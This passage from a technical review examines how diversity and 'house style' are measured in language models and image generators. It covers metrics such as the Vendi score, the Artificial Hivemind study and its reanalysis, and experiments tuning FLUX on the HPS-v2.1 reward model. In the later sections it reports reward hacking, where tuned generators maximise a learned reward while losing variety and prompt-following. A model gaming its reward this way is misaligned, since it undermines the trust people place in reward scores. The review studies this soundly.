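| Artistic Style Coverage (ASC) | estimated share of a painting collection that the generated styles reach, relative to real paintings | higher |
| Spatial Dispersion Index (SDI) | one minus the average overlap between object layouts | higher |
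| Photographic Variance Score (PVS) | sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast | higher |

IDS, which uses the face-recognition network ArcFace, can detect a generator that draws nearly the same face for every request. But ArcFace has to identify a person under different lighting and conditions, so waxy skin on faces with different bone structure may barely affect the score. Badly distorted faces could improve the score if their embeddings differ from one another.

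To compute ASC, Chen and colleagues match each generated picture to the painting with the nearest CSD embedding in a collection from WikiArt, then count the different paintings matched. From this count they estimate how many would be matched if the generator kept producing pictures forever. They express the estimate as a share of the collection and divide it by the corresponding share for a separate set of real paintings. A score of 1 would mean that the generated pictures match as much of the collection as real paintings do. Because WikiArt defines the range of styles, the score is of little use for measuring variety in photographic styles. If CSD embeddings also reflect subject matter, varied subjects could raise the score even if the styles were not varied.

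SDI is the only one of the four that compares pictures generated from the same prompt. A detector draws a box around each requested object. To compare two pictures, Chen and colleagues match the boxes so that they overlap as much as possible, add up the overlaps and divide by the larger number of boxes. Drawing the wrong number of objects can therefore count as variety and raise the score. For example, if one picture shows the two boats the prompt asked for and another shows two boats in the same places plus two extra, the similarity is only 2/4, or 0.5.

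PVS is the most direct measure of a shared tone, since it is computed from pixels without an encoder. It takes the average saturation, average brightness and contrast of each picture, then adds up how much these numbers vary across pictures. It does not measure texture, background blur or the other parts of a glossy look. It also does not use the prompts, so a generator that made dark pictures when asked for bright ones, and vice versa, could score as well as one that followed every request.

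IDS and ASC both measure the range of the outputs but not whether each picture has the feature its prompt named, so they are safer to read alongside a measure of prompt-following. Chen and colleagues report one, and they also asked people to judge diversity in the same four dimensions.

### Shared wording and shared meaning

The oldest measures for text count repeated strings. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. For example, "the lighthouse keeper lit the lamp and the lighthouse keeper slept" contains ten two-word sequences, of which eight are different, so its distinct-2 is 0.8.

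Self-BLEU measures overlap between outputs. BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, measures how many of one text's n-grams also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU scores each output with the other outputs as its references and averages the results, so a lower score means more variety. The compression ratio is the size of the combined outputs divided by their size after compression. Compression programs replace a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so a higher ratio means more repetition.

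All three measures depend on length. Common words recur more as a text gets longer, which lowers distinct-n, and compression programs usually compress longer texts more. This can distort comparisons in practice. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded a prompt in five ways, the median response length ranged from 0.74 to 3.01 times the median for the original prompt. Shared headings and list formats also count as repetition, even if the contents differ.

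Measures of wording give high variety scores to paraphrases of the same story and even higher scores to random words. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) note in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that simple n-gram measures can be gamed. They also varied the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely when raised. For models with standard tuning, a higher temperature lowered the judged quality of stories and, beyond a certain point, no longer made their content more diverse. Distinct-n would probably keep rising past that point, because garbled sentences contain unusual word combinations.

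N-gram measures are sensitive to exact wording, which is partly an advantage for detecting a house style. A stock phrase counts the same in a lighthouse story and a travel guide, so heavy n-gram overlap between unrelated texts is direct evidence of a shared style. The main thing these measures miss is a sentence pattern that the model repeats with different words each time.

Embeddings can detect paraphrases because sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings, but the similarity score depends mostly on topic. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same prompt typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.7, even when they expressed different ideas. For unrelated prompts, the similarity was 0.111 between responses from the same model and 0.109 between responses from different models. The researchers conclude that style alone adds almost nothing to the score when the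 topic differs.

These figures don't rule out a house style in the models. The encoder may not be sensitive enough to style, or all the models may write in the same style, which would raise both figures equally.

How well embeddings measure meaning is also uncertain. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a comparison by Tevet and Berant in which embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of content diversity but still did worse than human raters. All the neural measures did even worse when they could not rely on differences in wording. A score presented as a measure of content may therefore partly reflect wording.

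### Counting ideas

Another approach is to have a reader or a language model label each output, for instance by its main idea, and to count the labels. A plain count treats an idea that appears once the same as one that appears a hundred times. The effective number takes the shares into account. If p is the share of outputs with a given label, then

effective number = exp( −sum over labels of p ln p )

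The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the labels. The effective number is 2 when there are two equally common ideas, and about 2.1 when one idea makes up 87 percent of the outputs and thirteen others make up 1 percent each. Because such different distributions can have nearly the same effective number, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend reading it together with the share of the most common label.

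The researchers applied this measure to 750 responses to a request for a metaphor about time, using a language model to label what each response compared time to. The effective number was 6.23, but it fell to 1.86 when they excluded the 132 responses that offered several metaphors. Most of the apparent variety therefore came from responses that listed alternatives.

Outputs that fit no label can also distort the measurement. Under the strongest rewordings of the prompt, the share of responses that the labeling model could not classify rose from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. This increase lowers the most common idea's share of all responses, even if the classifiable ones are no more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the most common idea's share dropped less when they counted only the classifiable responses.

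The result also depends on how finely the labels divide the outputs. In Albuquerque and colleagues' test, annotators counted only three or four types in a set of eight chairs that were meant to be different, because materials such as metal, iron and aluminum looked alike. Using a language model to assign the labels introduces other biases. Schaeffer and colleagues cite evidence that models used as judges give higher ratings to text like their own and change their ratings when the instructions are reworded.

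Springer and colleagues use a language model to give each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location, the genre, the narrative structure and the imagery. They calculate the entropy of each attribute and average the eight values. Because some of these attributes describe manner as well as content, the method is more relevant to house style than a count of topics. The average cannot show whether particular labels tend to occur together. It would be the same whether Elias always lived in a lighthouse and Mara always lived in a forest, or each name appeared equally often in both places.

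### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extended the effective number to outputs that are similar to different degrees, so that nobody has to sort them into categories. For n outputs, one fills an n-by-n matrix K with the similarity of every pair, using 1 for the similarity of an output to itself. The score uses the eigenvalues λ of K/n:

Vendi score = exp( −sum over i of λᵢ ln λᵢ )

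The Vendi score uses the eigenvalues, which add up to one, in place of the label shares. For n outputs, it ranges from 1 when all are identical to n when they have nothing in common. If similarity is 1 for outputs with the same label and 0 otherwise, the score equals the effective number of labels.

If four outputs form two pairs, with identical outputs within each pair and nothing in common between the pairs, the eigenvalues of K/4 are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. With 0 ln 0 counted as 0, the entropy is ln 2, so the score is e^(ln 2) = 2.

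If every pair among four outputs has a similarity of 0.8, the largest eigenvalue is (1 + 3 × 0.8)/4, or 0.85, and the other three are (1 − 0.8)/4, or 0.05 each. The entropy is about 0.138 + 0.449 = 0.587, and the score is about 1.8.

The Vendi score can also differ between sets that have the same average pairwise similarity, which Friedman and Dieng illustrate with colored shapes. For example, suppose two stories have a similarity of 1 if they share both the hero's name and the setting, 0.5 if they share one of these, and 0 if they share neither. One set has four stories that cover every combination of two names and two settings. Another has two pairs of identical stories, and the pairs share neither name nor setting with each other. Both sets have the same average similarity, but the first has a higher Vendi score.

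| Set of four outputs | Average pairwise similarity | Vendi score | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs with nothing in common | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| Every pair 0.8 similar | 0.80 | about 1.8 | 1 to 4, depending on the labels |
| Every combination of two names and two settings | 0.33 | about 2.8 | 4, if each combination has its own label |

The first two rows differ greatly in average similarity but hardly at all in the Vendi score. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes variants of the score whose order sets how much weight common items get. At infinite order, the score is one divided by the largest eigenvalue, which gives 2 for the identical pairs and about 1.2 for the second set. The paper recommends this variant for detecting duplicates. For measuring diversity, it recommends variants of small order, which respond more to rare items.

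Measures with related formulas can give very different results. Schaeffer and colleagues also use effective rank, which applies the same exponential of entropy to the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Covariance describes variation around the mean, so effective rank excludes whatever the outputs have in common. The four outputs with a similarity of 0.8 have an effective rank of 3, as would four outputs with a similarity of 0.99. Among twelve topics for metaphors, time was the least diverse by average similarity within a model but one of the two most diverse by effective rank. The responses about time clustered tightly around the river metaphor, and the small differences among them were spread across many directions in the embedding space.

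The results of the prompting experiment also depended on the choice of measure. Asking models to write as a poet who avoids clichés raised the average effective rank within a model from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant.

The Vendi score misses differences that its encoder does not capture, and noise or unrelated outputs can raise it. Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure of quality. The score also depends on sample size, since eight pictures cannot score above 8, however varied the generator is. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) notes that with cosine similarity, the sample needed for a stable score depends on the number of dimensions in the embedding. Comparisons should therefore use the same encoder and the same number of outputs.

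Some researchers test whether their results depend on one encoder. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* reports that across four image encoders, real pictures were always at least as diverse as generated ones. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), methods for producing ideas ranked in much the same order under five text encoders, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 to the main encoder. Such agreement makes it unlikely that the results come from a quirk of one encoder, but it would also occur if all the encoders were sensitive to topic and not to style.

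Albuquerque and colleagues collected 24,591 human judgments of five image generators and found that the Vendi score, with a suitable encoder, matched people's judgments of diversity about 65 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 80 percent for pairs of generators that differed more. The score is therefore better evidence of a large difference in diversity than of a small one.

### Vague prompts and explicit requests

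A vague prompt tests what a generator does by default. Springer and colleagues, for example, asked only for a story beginning "Once upon a time". DivGenBench uses prompts that name a style, to test whether the generator can still produce it. The results can differ, since a generator might make glossy pictures whenever the prompt leaves the style open and still produce a good woodcut on request.

Under a vague prompt, almost any difference between outputs counts as variety, including a change of subject or a failure to tell a story. Under explicit prompts, much of the variety comes from the prompts themselves, so a model can score well and still have a strong default look. Springer and colleagues also tried an intermediate prompt that asked for several different stories without saying how they should differ. Tuned models produced more diverse stories with this prompt, but still less diverse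 than those of the models before tuning.

The two kinds of failure also support different conclusions. A narrow default may come from training that amplified a mild preference many people share. That explanation is less plausible when a generator returns bright colors to a user who asked for muted ones, because the user has stated the opposite preference. Even then, one must check that the reference model could produce muted colors, since the generator may never have been able to.

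### Measures that bear on a house style

The most relevant measures compare style across different subjects. For images, these are the tonal values that PVS is based on and the similarity of style descriptors. Both the average and the spread matter. If the spread of saturation falls, the pictures have become more alike, and the average shows whether they have converged on vivid colors or on gray.

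Running the tuned generator and its reference model on the same prompts helps separate style from subject. A style descriptor may respond partly to subjects such as gardens and rivers, but that effect should be similar for both models as long as both draw what the prompts ask for. If pictures of unrelated subjects then look more alike after tuning, a shared style is the more likely explanation. Human raters can make the same comparison if asked to judge features such as surface texture and lighting instead of overall variety.

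The closest counterparts for text are the rates at which phrases, names and sentence patterns recur across unrelated prompts, along with labels for features such as narrative structure and imagery. These rates need a null baseline from ordinary human texts, which also share common phrases. The character names in Mozo Quesada and colleagues' work are convenient because a program can count them without an encoder. But a developer could remove Elias and Elara with a simple filter, which would improve the count without changing the rest of the style.

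## Observed similarity among released language models

Anyone can buy access to most commercial language models, so researchers can compare models from many developers even though the developers rarely disclose how they trained them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest such comparisons, reports that a model tends to repeat itself on open-ended prompts and that models from different developers tend to give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues have since reanalyzed the paper's central evidence and found much of it weaker than it first appears.

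### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues selected about 26,000 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a motto or a product description, from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They used 100 of these prompts to compare more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, with sampling settings that allowed considerable randomness, and the researchers computed the embedding similarity of the answers.

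When a model answered the same prompt 50 times, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with a model from Alibaba's Qwen series. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models returned identical mottos, but Alibaba made both models, so this is weak evidence of agreement between companies.

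The study also tested how well the models' answers could be told apart. For each prompt, the researchers pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and selected the 50 that were most similar to one another. On average, these came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would have come from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues add that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models. Eight is therefore closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, but it is unclear what the number would be for 25 varied human writers.

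The study's best-known example uses the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and found a large cluster comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

### How similar should answers to the same prompt be?

A similarity of 0.8 is remarkable only if it exceeds the null baseline, which is the similarity expected without the claimed convergence. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues measured the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated that measurement on the original responses and got a median similarity of about 0.11.

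This baseline is easy to exceed because it compares answers to different prompts, such as an introduction to an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Any two answers to the same prompt will be more alike than these if both stay on the subject. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

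They identified such pairs in two ways. For 50 prompts, they grouped the answers by their embeddings and compared answers from different groups, which gave a median similarity of 0.723. Because this method uses the same embeddings to define the groups and to measure similarity, they also had a language model read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and label each answer's main idea. Answers with different labels had a median similarity of 0.703. Jiang and colleagues' lowest average similarity between two models was 0.71, which is close to both medians.

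| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to the language model's labels | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to embedding groups | 32% |
| Same prompt and same model, as Jiang and colleagues report for min-p sampling | 61.2% |

Min-p is a token-sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the original figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high. The 61.2 percent figure is 1.9 times the 32 percent baseline and 3.1 times the 20 percent baseline, so some extra similarity remains even against the stricter baseline.

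The remaining similarity shows that models repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people. The stricter baseline contains only pairs that do not share an idea. If a hundred people answered the same prompt, some would also have the same idea, so their answers would exceed the baseline too.

The ratio may also compare two different quantities. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61.2 percent as a share of pairs, but their 79 percent for ordinary sampling is the share of cases in which the average over all pairs exceeded 0.8. If the 61.2 percent is also a share of averages, dividing it by a share of individual pairs does not show how much similarity remains.

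The stricter baseline could also hide a style shared by all the models, because it contains only model-written answers. If every model writes about time in the same register, a river metaphor and a thief metaphor will look more alike than they would from two human writers. The encoder barely detects a shared style across unrelated prompts, but Schaeffer and colleagues note that style might still make answers on the same topic more similar. Settling this would require a comparison with human answers.

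### Why the river metaphor is ambiguous

The two groups in the plot describe the answers poorly. The plot reduces high-dimensional embeddings to two dimensions, and in Schaeffer and colleagues' own data those two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation.

Of 750 labeled answers about time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 604 (80.5 percent) mentioned a river. A sculptor appeared in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because some answers included several metaphors. Many other comparisons appeared less often, including a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher. Among the 617 answers with only one metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river.

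Jiang and colleagues also shared 2,150 of their original answers, from 43 models with publicly available weights. The river metaphor appeared in 90.2 percent of these answers and the weaving metaphor in 3.3 percent. The reanalysis therefore contradicts the claim of two clusters but confirms that one metaphor dominates. Time was also a favorable example because it was one of the topics with the least varied answers.

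Schaeffer and colleagues trace the metaphor of time as a river back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus and note that its dominance in model outputs is consistent with both a collapse of variety and a faithful imitation of human writing. A model that writes a river metaphor 80.5 percent of the time has lost no variety if about 80 percent of people would do the same when given this prompt, but it has become much narrower than its human sources if only 30 percent would.

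Even in the second case, the reward may be accurate. Preference tuning with a β of 0.1 would raise the river's share from 30 to 80.5 percent if raters chose it only about 56 percent of the time, by the same calculation as for the lighthouse stories. The observed share could therefore come from a mild preference that was measured accurately or from a reward model that overrates the river.

How often people write something is different from how much they like to read it. Many people may use a river metaphor because it comes to mind first, but still prefer an unfamiliar metaphor when they see one. A matched set of human answers would show whether the models imitate people faithfully, but people would have to compare the answers to show whether the models' most frequent ones match shared taste.

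### Comparisons with human writing

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from paid online workers. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use the submissions as a baseline. They also warn that people often give identical answers when a prompt has few natural answers, such as completing "as busy as a". Identical answers from two models are therefore less surprising for a short motto than for a long story.

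*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, with stories that language models wrote from the same prompts. Annotators read a reference story and chose which of two other stories was closer to it in narrative. They overwhelmingly judged the models' stories to be closer to other models' stories, and similarity was especially high among stories from the same model. Human stories were consistently less alike.

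People and models wrote from the same prompts, so the prompts alone cannot explain this difference. The human stories may be more varied partly because each may come from a different writer, while each model wrote many. But that does not explain why stories from different models also resembled one another. Forum writers may also be unusually keen to stand out, since readers can see their stories next to others on the same prompt. The gap might be smaller for people without such an audience.

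Hamilton and Mimno used word counts, which do not depend on an encoder. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, using five versions of a request to write or tell a story. At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 percent and "Elias" in 26.5 percent. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. The eleven words were similarly rare in amateur stories from r/WritingPrompts.

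The conventions of fiction in general cannot explain a ratio of about 900. However, the novelists and forum writers were not responding to a bare request for a story. People who had to invent one on the spot might also rely on a few stock characters, though they probably would not all choose a lighthouse keeper. The word counts are therefore strong evidence that the models do not reproduce the frequencies of published or amateur fiction, but weaker evidence about how people would answer the same request.

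### Repeated character names

Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured the repetition of names in 44,782 stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five things shown in simple pictures or listed in words. To measure concentration, the researchers used the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name, which they call the Slop Ratio. If N is the number of named characters and c is the number of characters with a given name, then

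Slop Ratio = (sum over names of c × (c − 1)) / (N × (N − 1))

For example, if four of ten characters are called Elara, two are called Elias and the other four have unique names, the ratio is (12 + 2) / 90, or about 16 percent. The measure needs no list of suspicious names, so it also detects names that nobody expected to recur.

Without any intervention, the average was 7.3 percent. The names' popularity among real people does not explain this repetition. In French, Leo was the most common name in both the stories and the civil registry, but it accounted for 16.6 percent of generated characters and only 0.7 percent of births. In the other three languages, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in the registry. A registry is an imperfect baseline, since novelists do not choose names with the same frequencies as parents.

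The researchers then told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names. The part of the Slop Ratio due to names given to at least 2 percent of the model's original characters fell from 7.0 to 0.2 percentage points, while the part due to all other names rose to 1.4 points. Google's Gemma used Hemlock 44 times, and a version trained to avoid clichés used Fitzwilliam 51 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another.

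They write that the replacement names are just as heavily concentrated, but their averages show a smaller effect. The two parts add up to about 1.6 percent after the ban, compared with 7.3 percent before it. Some of the increase in other names is also arithmetic. If the banned names had belonged to 60 percent of the characters and the remaining names kept their relative frequencies, each remaining name would become 2.5 times as common, and its contribution to the ratio would be about 6 times as large. The balloon effect alone therefore does not show that the models have a second set of strong favorites.

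The ban also changed the kind of names the models chose. In English, the share of characters whose first name appears in the civil registry fell from 52.2 to 20.2 percent, and in German from 42.7 to 8.7 percent. Llama 3.3 70B was the extreme case. It seldom named its characters, but when given a list of forbidden names it began naming characters and used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not significantly change the average concentration.

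A different method worked much better. The model first wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each, and a program chose one set. Choosing according to the stated probabilities reduced the Slop Ratio by 89 percent, and also rejecting names that had become too common brought the reduction to 95 percent. The models could evidently produce a wide range of names but seldom did so when writing stories in their usual way.

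This result makes the repetition look like a narrow default rather than a lost ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, the effect was similar but weaker. Among classifiable answers, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent under the strongest rewordings, though the number of ideas hardly changed.

Readers did not clearly prefer the more varied names. Three people compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. When they compared the strictest version of the method with ordinary output, the majority found the strict version's names more natural in six pairs and the ordinary names more natural in two, with four ties. Twelve pairs are too few to establish a preference. The test also cannot measure how much people dislike the repetition itself, because readers who see two stories at a time cannot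 tell that Elara appears in hundreds of others.

### The revised Hivemind paper

Jiang and colleagues have revised their paper on several points that Schaeffer and colleagues criticize. The critics quote the paper as saying that the answers about time "form just two primary clusters", but the caption now describes two prominent regions in the two-dimensional plot. It also states that the comparison with unrelated prompts is "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence".

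The earlier version concluded from min-p's failure that developers needed to address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p had never been shown to increase diversity, so its failure was little evidence about other prompting or sampling methods. The current version presents training as one part of a broader approach. It does not cite Schaeffer and colleagues' reanalysis, so it is unclear whether the changes respond to it. The original team does not appear to have published a separate reply.

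### What agreement between companies proves

If people share a taste for a certain kind of answer, companies that study their users independently should discover it and build models that give that kind of answer. Their models should then be similar, but models with a common origin should be similar too. The observed similarity favors shared taste over common origin only to the extent that the companies worked independently.

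Suppose, for illustration, that a company's model has a 50 percent chance of favoring lighthouses if readers like them, and a 5 percent chance if the habit comes from a flaw in the company's own reward model. One model that favors lighthouses then gives a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of shared taste. Four such models from companies that trained independently would give a ratio of 10,000. If all four companies used the same preference data, the ratio would stay near 10.

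Counting models can further exaggerate the number of independent cases. Mozo Quesada and colleagues' 20 models include versions of the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and Schaeffer and colleagues' 15 come from only three companies. When the same phrase turns up in 20 models, the number of independent cases depends on how many separate sources of training data and judgments those models have.

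The best evidence for a common source of the lighthouse stories comes from OLMo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in the data from the later stages of its training, and 3,053 of them contained at least one of the eleven words. The training stories are a possible source for OLMo 3's output, but the other three developers have not published their data, so a connection to their models remains unproven.

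The same data show how one company's model can influence another's. About three-quarters of the stories came from WildChat, which records conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets derived from it. The names of some smaller sources refer to R1 and QwQ, reasoning models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which suggests that those models wrote part of the material. But the eleven words were rarer in the WildChat group than in most of the other sources, so the group's size alone does not show that Elias came from it. Derived datasets may also keep the users' requests but replace ChatGPT's answers.

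Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or contamination with synthetic text may explain the similarity between models, but say they cannot identify the cause. OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen models were relatively similar even to models outside their own families. This could be because other developers trained on their outputs, or because these models were closest to what most users want.

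Shared reward models could produce agreement even if every company collected its own texts. Jiang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They gathered 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of six highly ranked reward models. The scores matched the average human ratings less well for answers that people rated about equally and for those on which raters disagreed. They conclude that reward models assign different scores to answers that people consider equally good, which could lead a generator to favor one of them for no good reason.

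Some of the drop would occur even with an accurate reward model, because when all the answers in a group are about equally good, the differences between their average ratings are mostly chance, which no score can predict. The result also does not show that the reward models err in the same direction. If one overrated rivers and another overrated thieves, the companies using them would produce language models with different habits. The errors could explain similarity between companies' models only if they coincided, either because the reward models were trained on the same comparisons or because raters everywhere share a bias, such as a liking for the familiar.

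Names provide evidence both for and against a single common origin. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in English, Spanish, French and German, which is hard to explain by the separate customs of each language's readers. But Tiber was common in Gemma's English output and not among its most common names in Spanish or French, and the lists of the 50 most common names overlapped little between languages. A shared source may account for the few names that recur in all four languages, while each developer's own training shapes the rest.

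## Experiments that train image generators on a known reward

Outsiders can only guess which rewards shaped a commercial model, but in a controlled experiment, researchers choose the reward. They tune an open image generator on a reward model that anyone can download, and give the generator the same prompts before and after tuning. The score from that reward model should rise because training maximizes it, so scores from judges not used in training are more informative. If those scores also rise, the images have probably improved in ways that several judges can detect. If they fall, the generator has probably learned to produce features that only the reward model used in training scores highly.

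Researchers can also change only the reward. If a generator develops saturated colors under one reward and plain, object-centered scenes under another, the difference must come from the reward, because the generator's original training data did not change. Comparisons of released models cannot separate the effects of the reward from those of the training data.

Two early examples of this design, both from 2023, are DDPO and DRaFT. DDPO, by Black and colleagues, learns from the scores alone, and one of its rewards was LAION's aesthetic predictor. DRaFT, by Clark and colleagues, also uses the reward model's gradient, which indicates how to change a picture to raise its score. Hong, Kao and colleagues recount in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that generators tuned with DRaFT sometimes lost variety and developed visual patterns specific to their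 reward.

### FLUX tuned on HPS-v2.1

Chen and colleagues ran one of the most detailed experiments of this kind on style, which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. They started with FLUX.1-dev, an open generator from Black Forest Labs, and tuned it on HPS-v2.1, a later version of Wu and colleagues' reward model. One of the algorithms they tested, Flow-GRPO, generates a group of pictures for each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. After 300 training steps, they scored the pictures with several other judges and with DivGenBench.

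| Measure | FLUX before tuning | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 (the trained reward) | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.417 | 5.888 | 6.450 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 | 1.771 |
| Q-Align | 4.922 | 4.969 | 4.969 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.246 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
| Artistic Style Coverage | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Photographic Variance Score | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.412 |

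ImageReward and PickScore are reward models trained on other collections of human choices, and Q-Align rates visual quality. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the requested objects with the right number, colors and positions. The last column shows Chen and colleagues' method, which trains on a corrected version of the same reward.

Flow-GRPO raised the reward score by 18 percent and reduced style coverage by 75 percent. The average similarity between faces also rose, from 0.280 to 0.391. DanceGRPO, a related algorithm, reached nearly the same reward score, 0.361, but kept a style coverage of 0.130. The reward score alone therefore doesn't determine how much variety a generator loses.

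The tuned generators also failed to follow explicit requests. They produced near-identical faces for prompts that described different people, and kept their usual look when a prompt asked for low-key lighting or a black-and-white picture. These failures, together with FLUX's wide tonal range before tuning, make shared taste a less plausible explanation.

People also noticed the loss. Chen and colleagues showed 20 evaluators sets of pictures from five generators and asked which generator best reflected the requested variety. For tone, they chose untuned FLUX 26.7 percent of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7 percent. For style, the shares were 18.2 and 8.6 percent. Random choices would have given each generator 20 percent.

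The fall in GenEval is a different kind of evidence, because counting objects does not depend on taste. HPS-v2.1 scores a picture against its prompt, so a high score is supposed to mean that the picture fits the prompt and looks good. Missing objects therefore matter even if people like the new look enough to forgive them.

### Whether the other judges share the bias

Among the outside judges, the aesthetic predictor's score fell by about half a point, PickScore barely moved, and ImageReward and Q-Align rose slightly. The two increases could mean that the pictures improved in some respects, or that ImageReward and Q-Align overrate the same features as HPS-v2.1.

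Q-Align is of little use here because its scale ends at 5 and FLUX already scored 4.922 before tuning. Q-Align also gave Flow-GRPO and D²-Align the same average score, although they differ greatly on every measure of variety in the table.

ImageReward is more informative because it scored D²-Align higher than Flow-GRPO, even though D²-Align has the lower HPS-v2.1 score. If ImageReward overrated the Flow-GRPO look as much as HPS-v2.1 does, Flow-GRPO should have received the highest score. D²-Align's advantage may partly come from pictures that match their prompts better, since the ImageReward score depends partly on the prompt. ImageReward may still share some of the bias.

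Hong and colleagues tested several of these judges on 202 pairs of pictures they had collected. Both pictures in a pair were made for the same prompt, but only one had a visible artifact, such as a distorted object. The researchers counted how often each judge gave the undamaged picture the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The rate was 53 percent for HPS, 68 percent for ImageReward and 51 percent for DeQA, a model that rates image quality. It was only 42 percent for LAION's aesthetic predictor, which means the predictor scored the damaged picture higher more often than the undamaged one.

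ImageReward therefore seems to detect damage better than HPS, but it still got 62 of the 202 pairs wrong. The test also provides little information about gloss, because a picture can be glossy without any distorted objects. A small increase in ImageReward is weak evidence that people would like the pictures more.

A direct vote between pictures from FLUX and Flow-GRPO would be more informative, because the observed share of votes could be compared with the share that HPS-v2.1 predicts. The raw score is a cosine similarity, so calculating the predicted share would require multiplying the difference of 0.057 by the reward model's scale factor and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula.

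### Correcting the direction of the reward

Chen and colleagues noticed that HPS-v2.1 gave a glossy picture a lower score, closer to human judgment, when they added the word "realistic" to its prompt. A suitable change to the prompt could therefore offset the reward model's bias toward glossy pictures, and they based their method for changing the direction of the reward on this observation.

Choosing such words by hand is slow, so D²-Align learns a correction that need not correspond to any word. HPS-v2.1 turns the picture and the prompt into embeddings and scores their cosine similarity. If e is the prompt's embedding and b is the correction vector, the method forms two shifted embeddings, scales each to length one, and combines them:

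e₊ = normalize(e + b)

e₋ = normalize(e − b)

corrected embedding = e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋)

Without the scaling to length one, this would equal e + 2b. The corrected reward is the picture's similarity to this embedding instead of the original.

The first stage keeps FLUX fixed and trains the vector b for 3,000 steps. The second stage fixes b and tunes FLUX on the corrected reward for 20 steps. The first stage uses no new human judgments and adjusts b to maximize the corrected scores of pictures from untuned FLUX, so it probably makes the reward more favorable to FLUX's existing look. In this respect it resembles a KL penalty. Human judgments of the results are needed to tell whether the correction also brings the reward closer to human taste.

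Chen and colleagues tested this with 100 prompts. For each prompt, 20 evaluators saw one unlabeled picture from each of five generators, in random order, and chose the best. D²-Align received 48.2 percent of the votes for overall preference, 61.7 percent for detail, and 52.2 percent for matching the prompt, but only 29.0 percent for color. Color is the criterion closest to the glossy look, so people were much more divided about the look than about detail.

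The overall vote suggests that HPS-v2.1, the original reward, overstated how much people liked the pictures from Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. HPS-v2.1 ranks both above D²-Align, but people chose D²-Align most often. Votes for the glossy look may have been split between the other two, but D²-Align received 48.2 percent of the votes, so their combined share was at most 51.8 percent.

D²-Align also produced more varied styles than FLUX did before tuning, with a style coverage of 0.253 compared with 0.179. This is hard to attribute to weak training alone. When Chen and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP together, it matched D²-Align's HPS-v2.1 score of 0.343, but its style coverage was only 0.133. But the two runs used different algorithms, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

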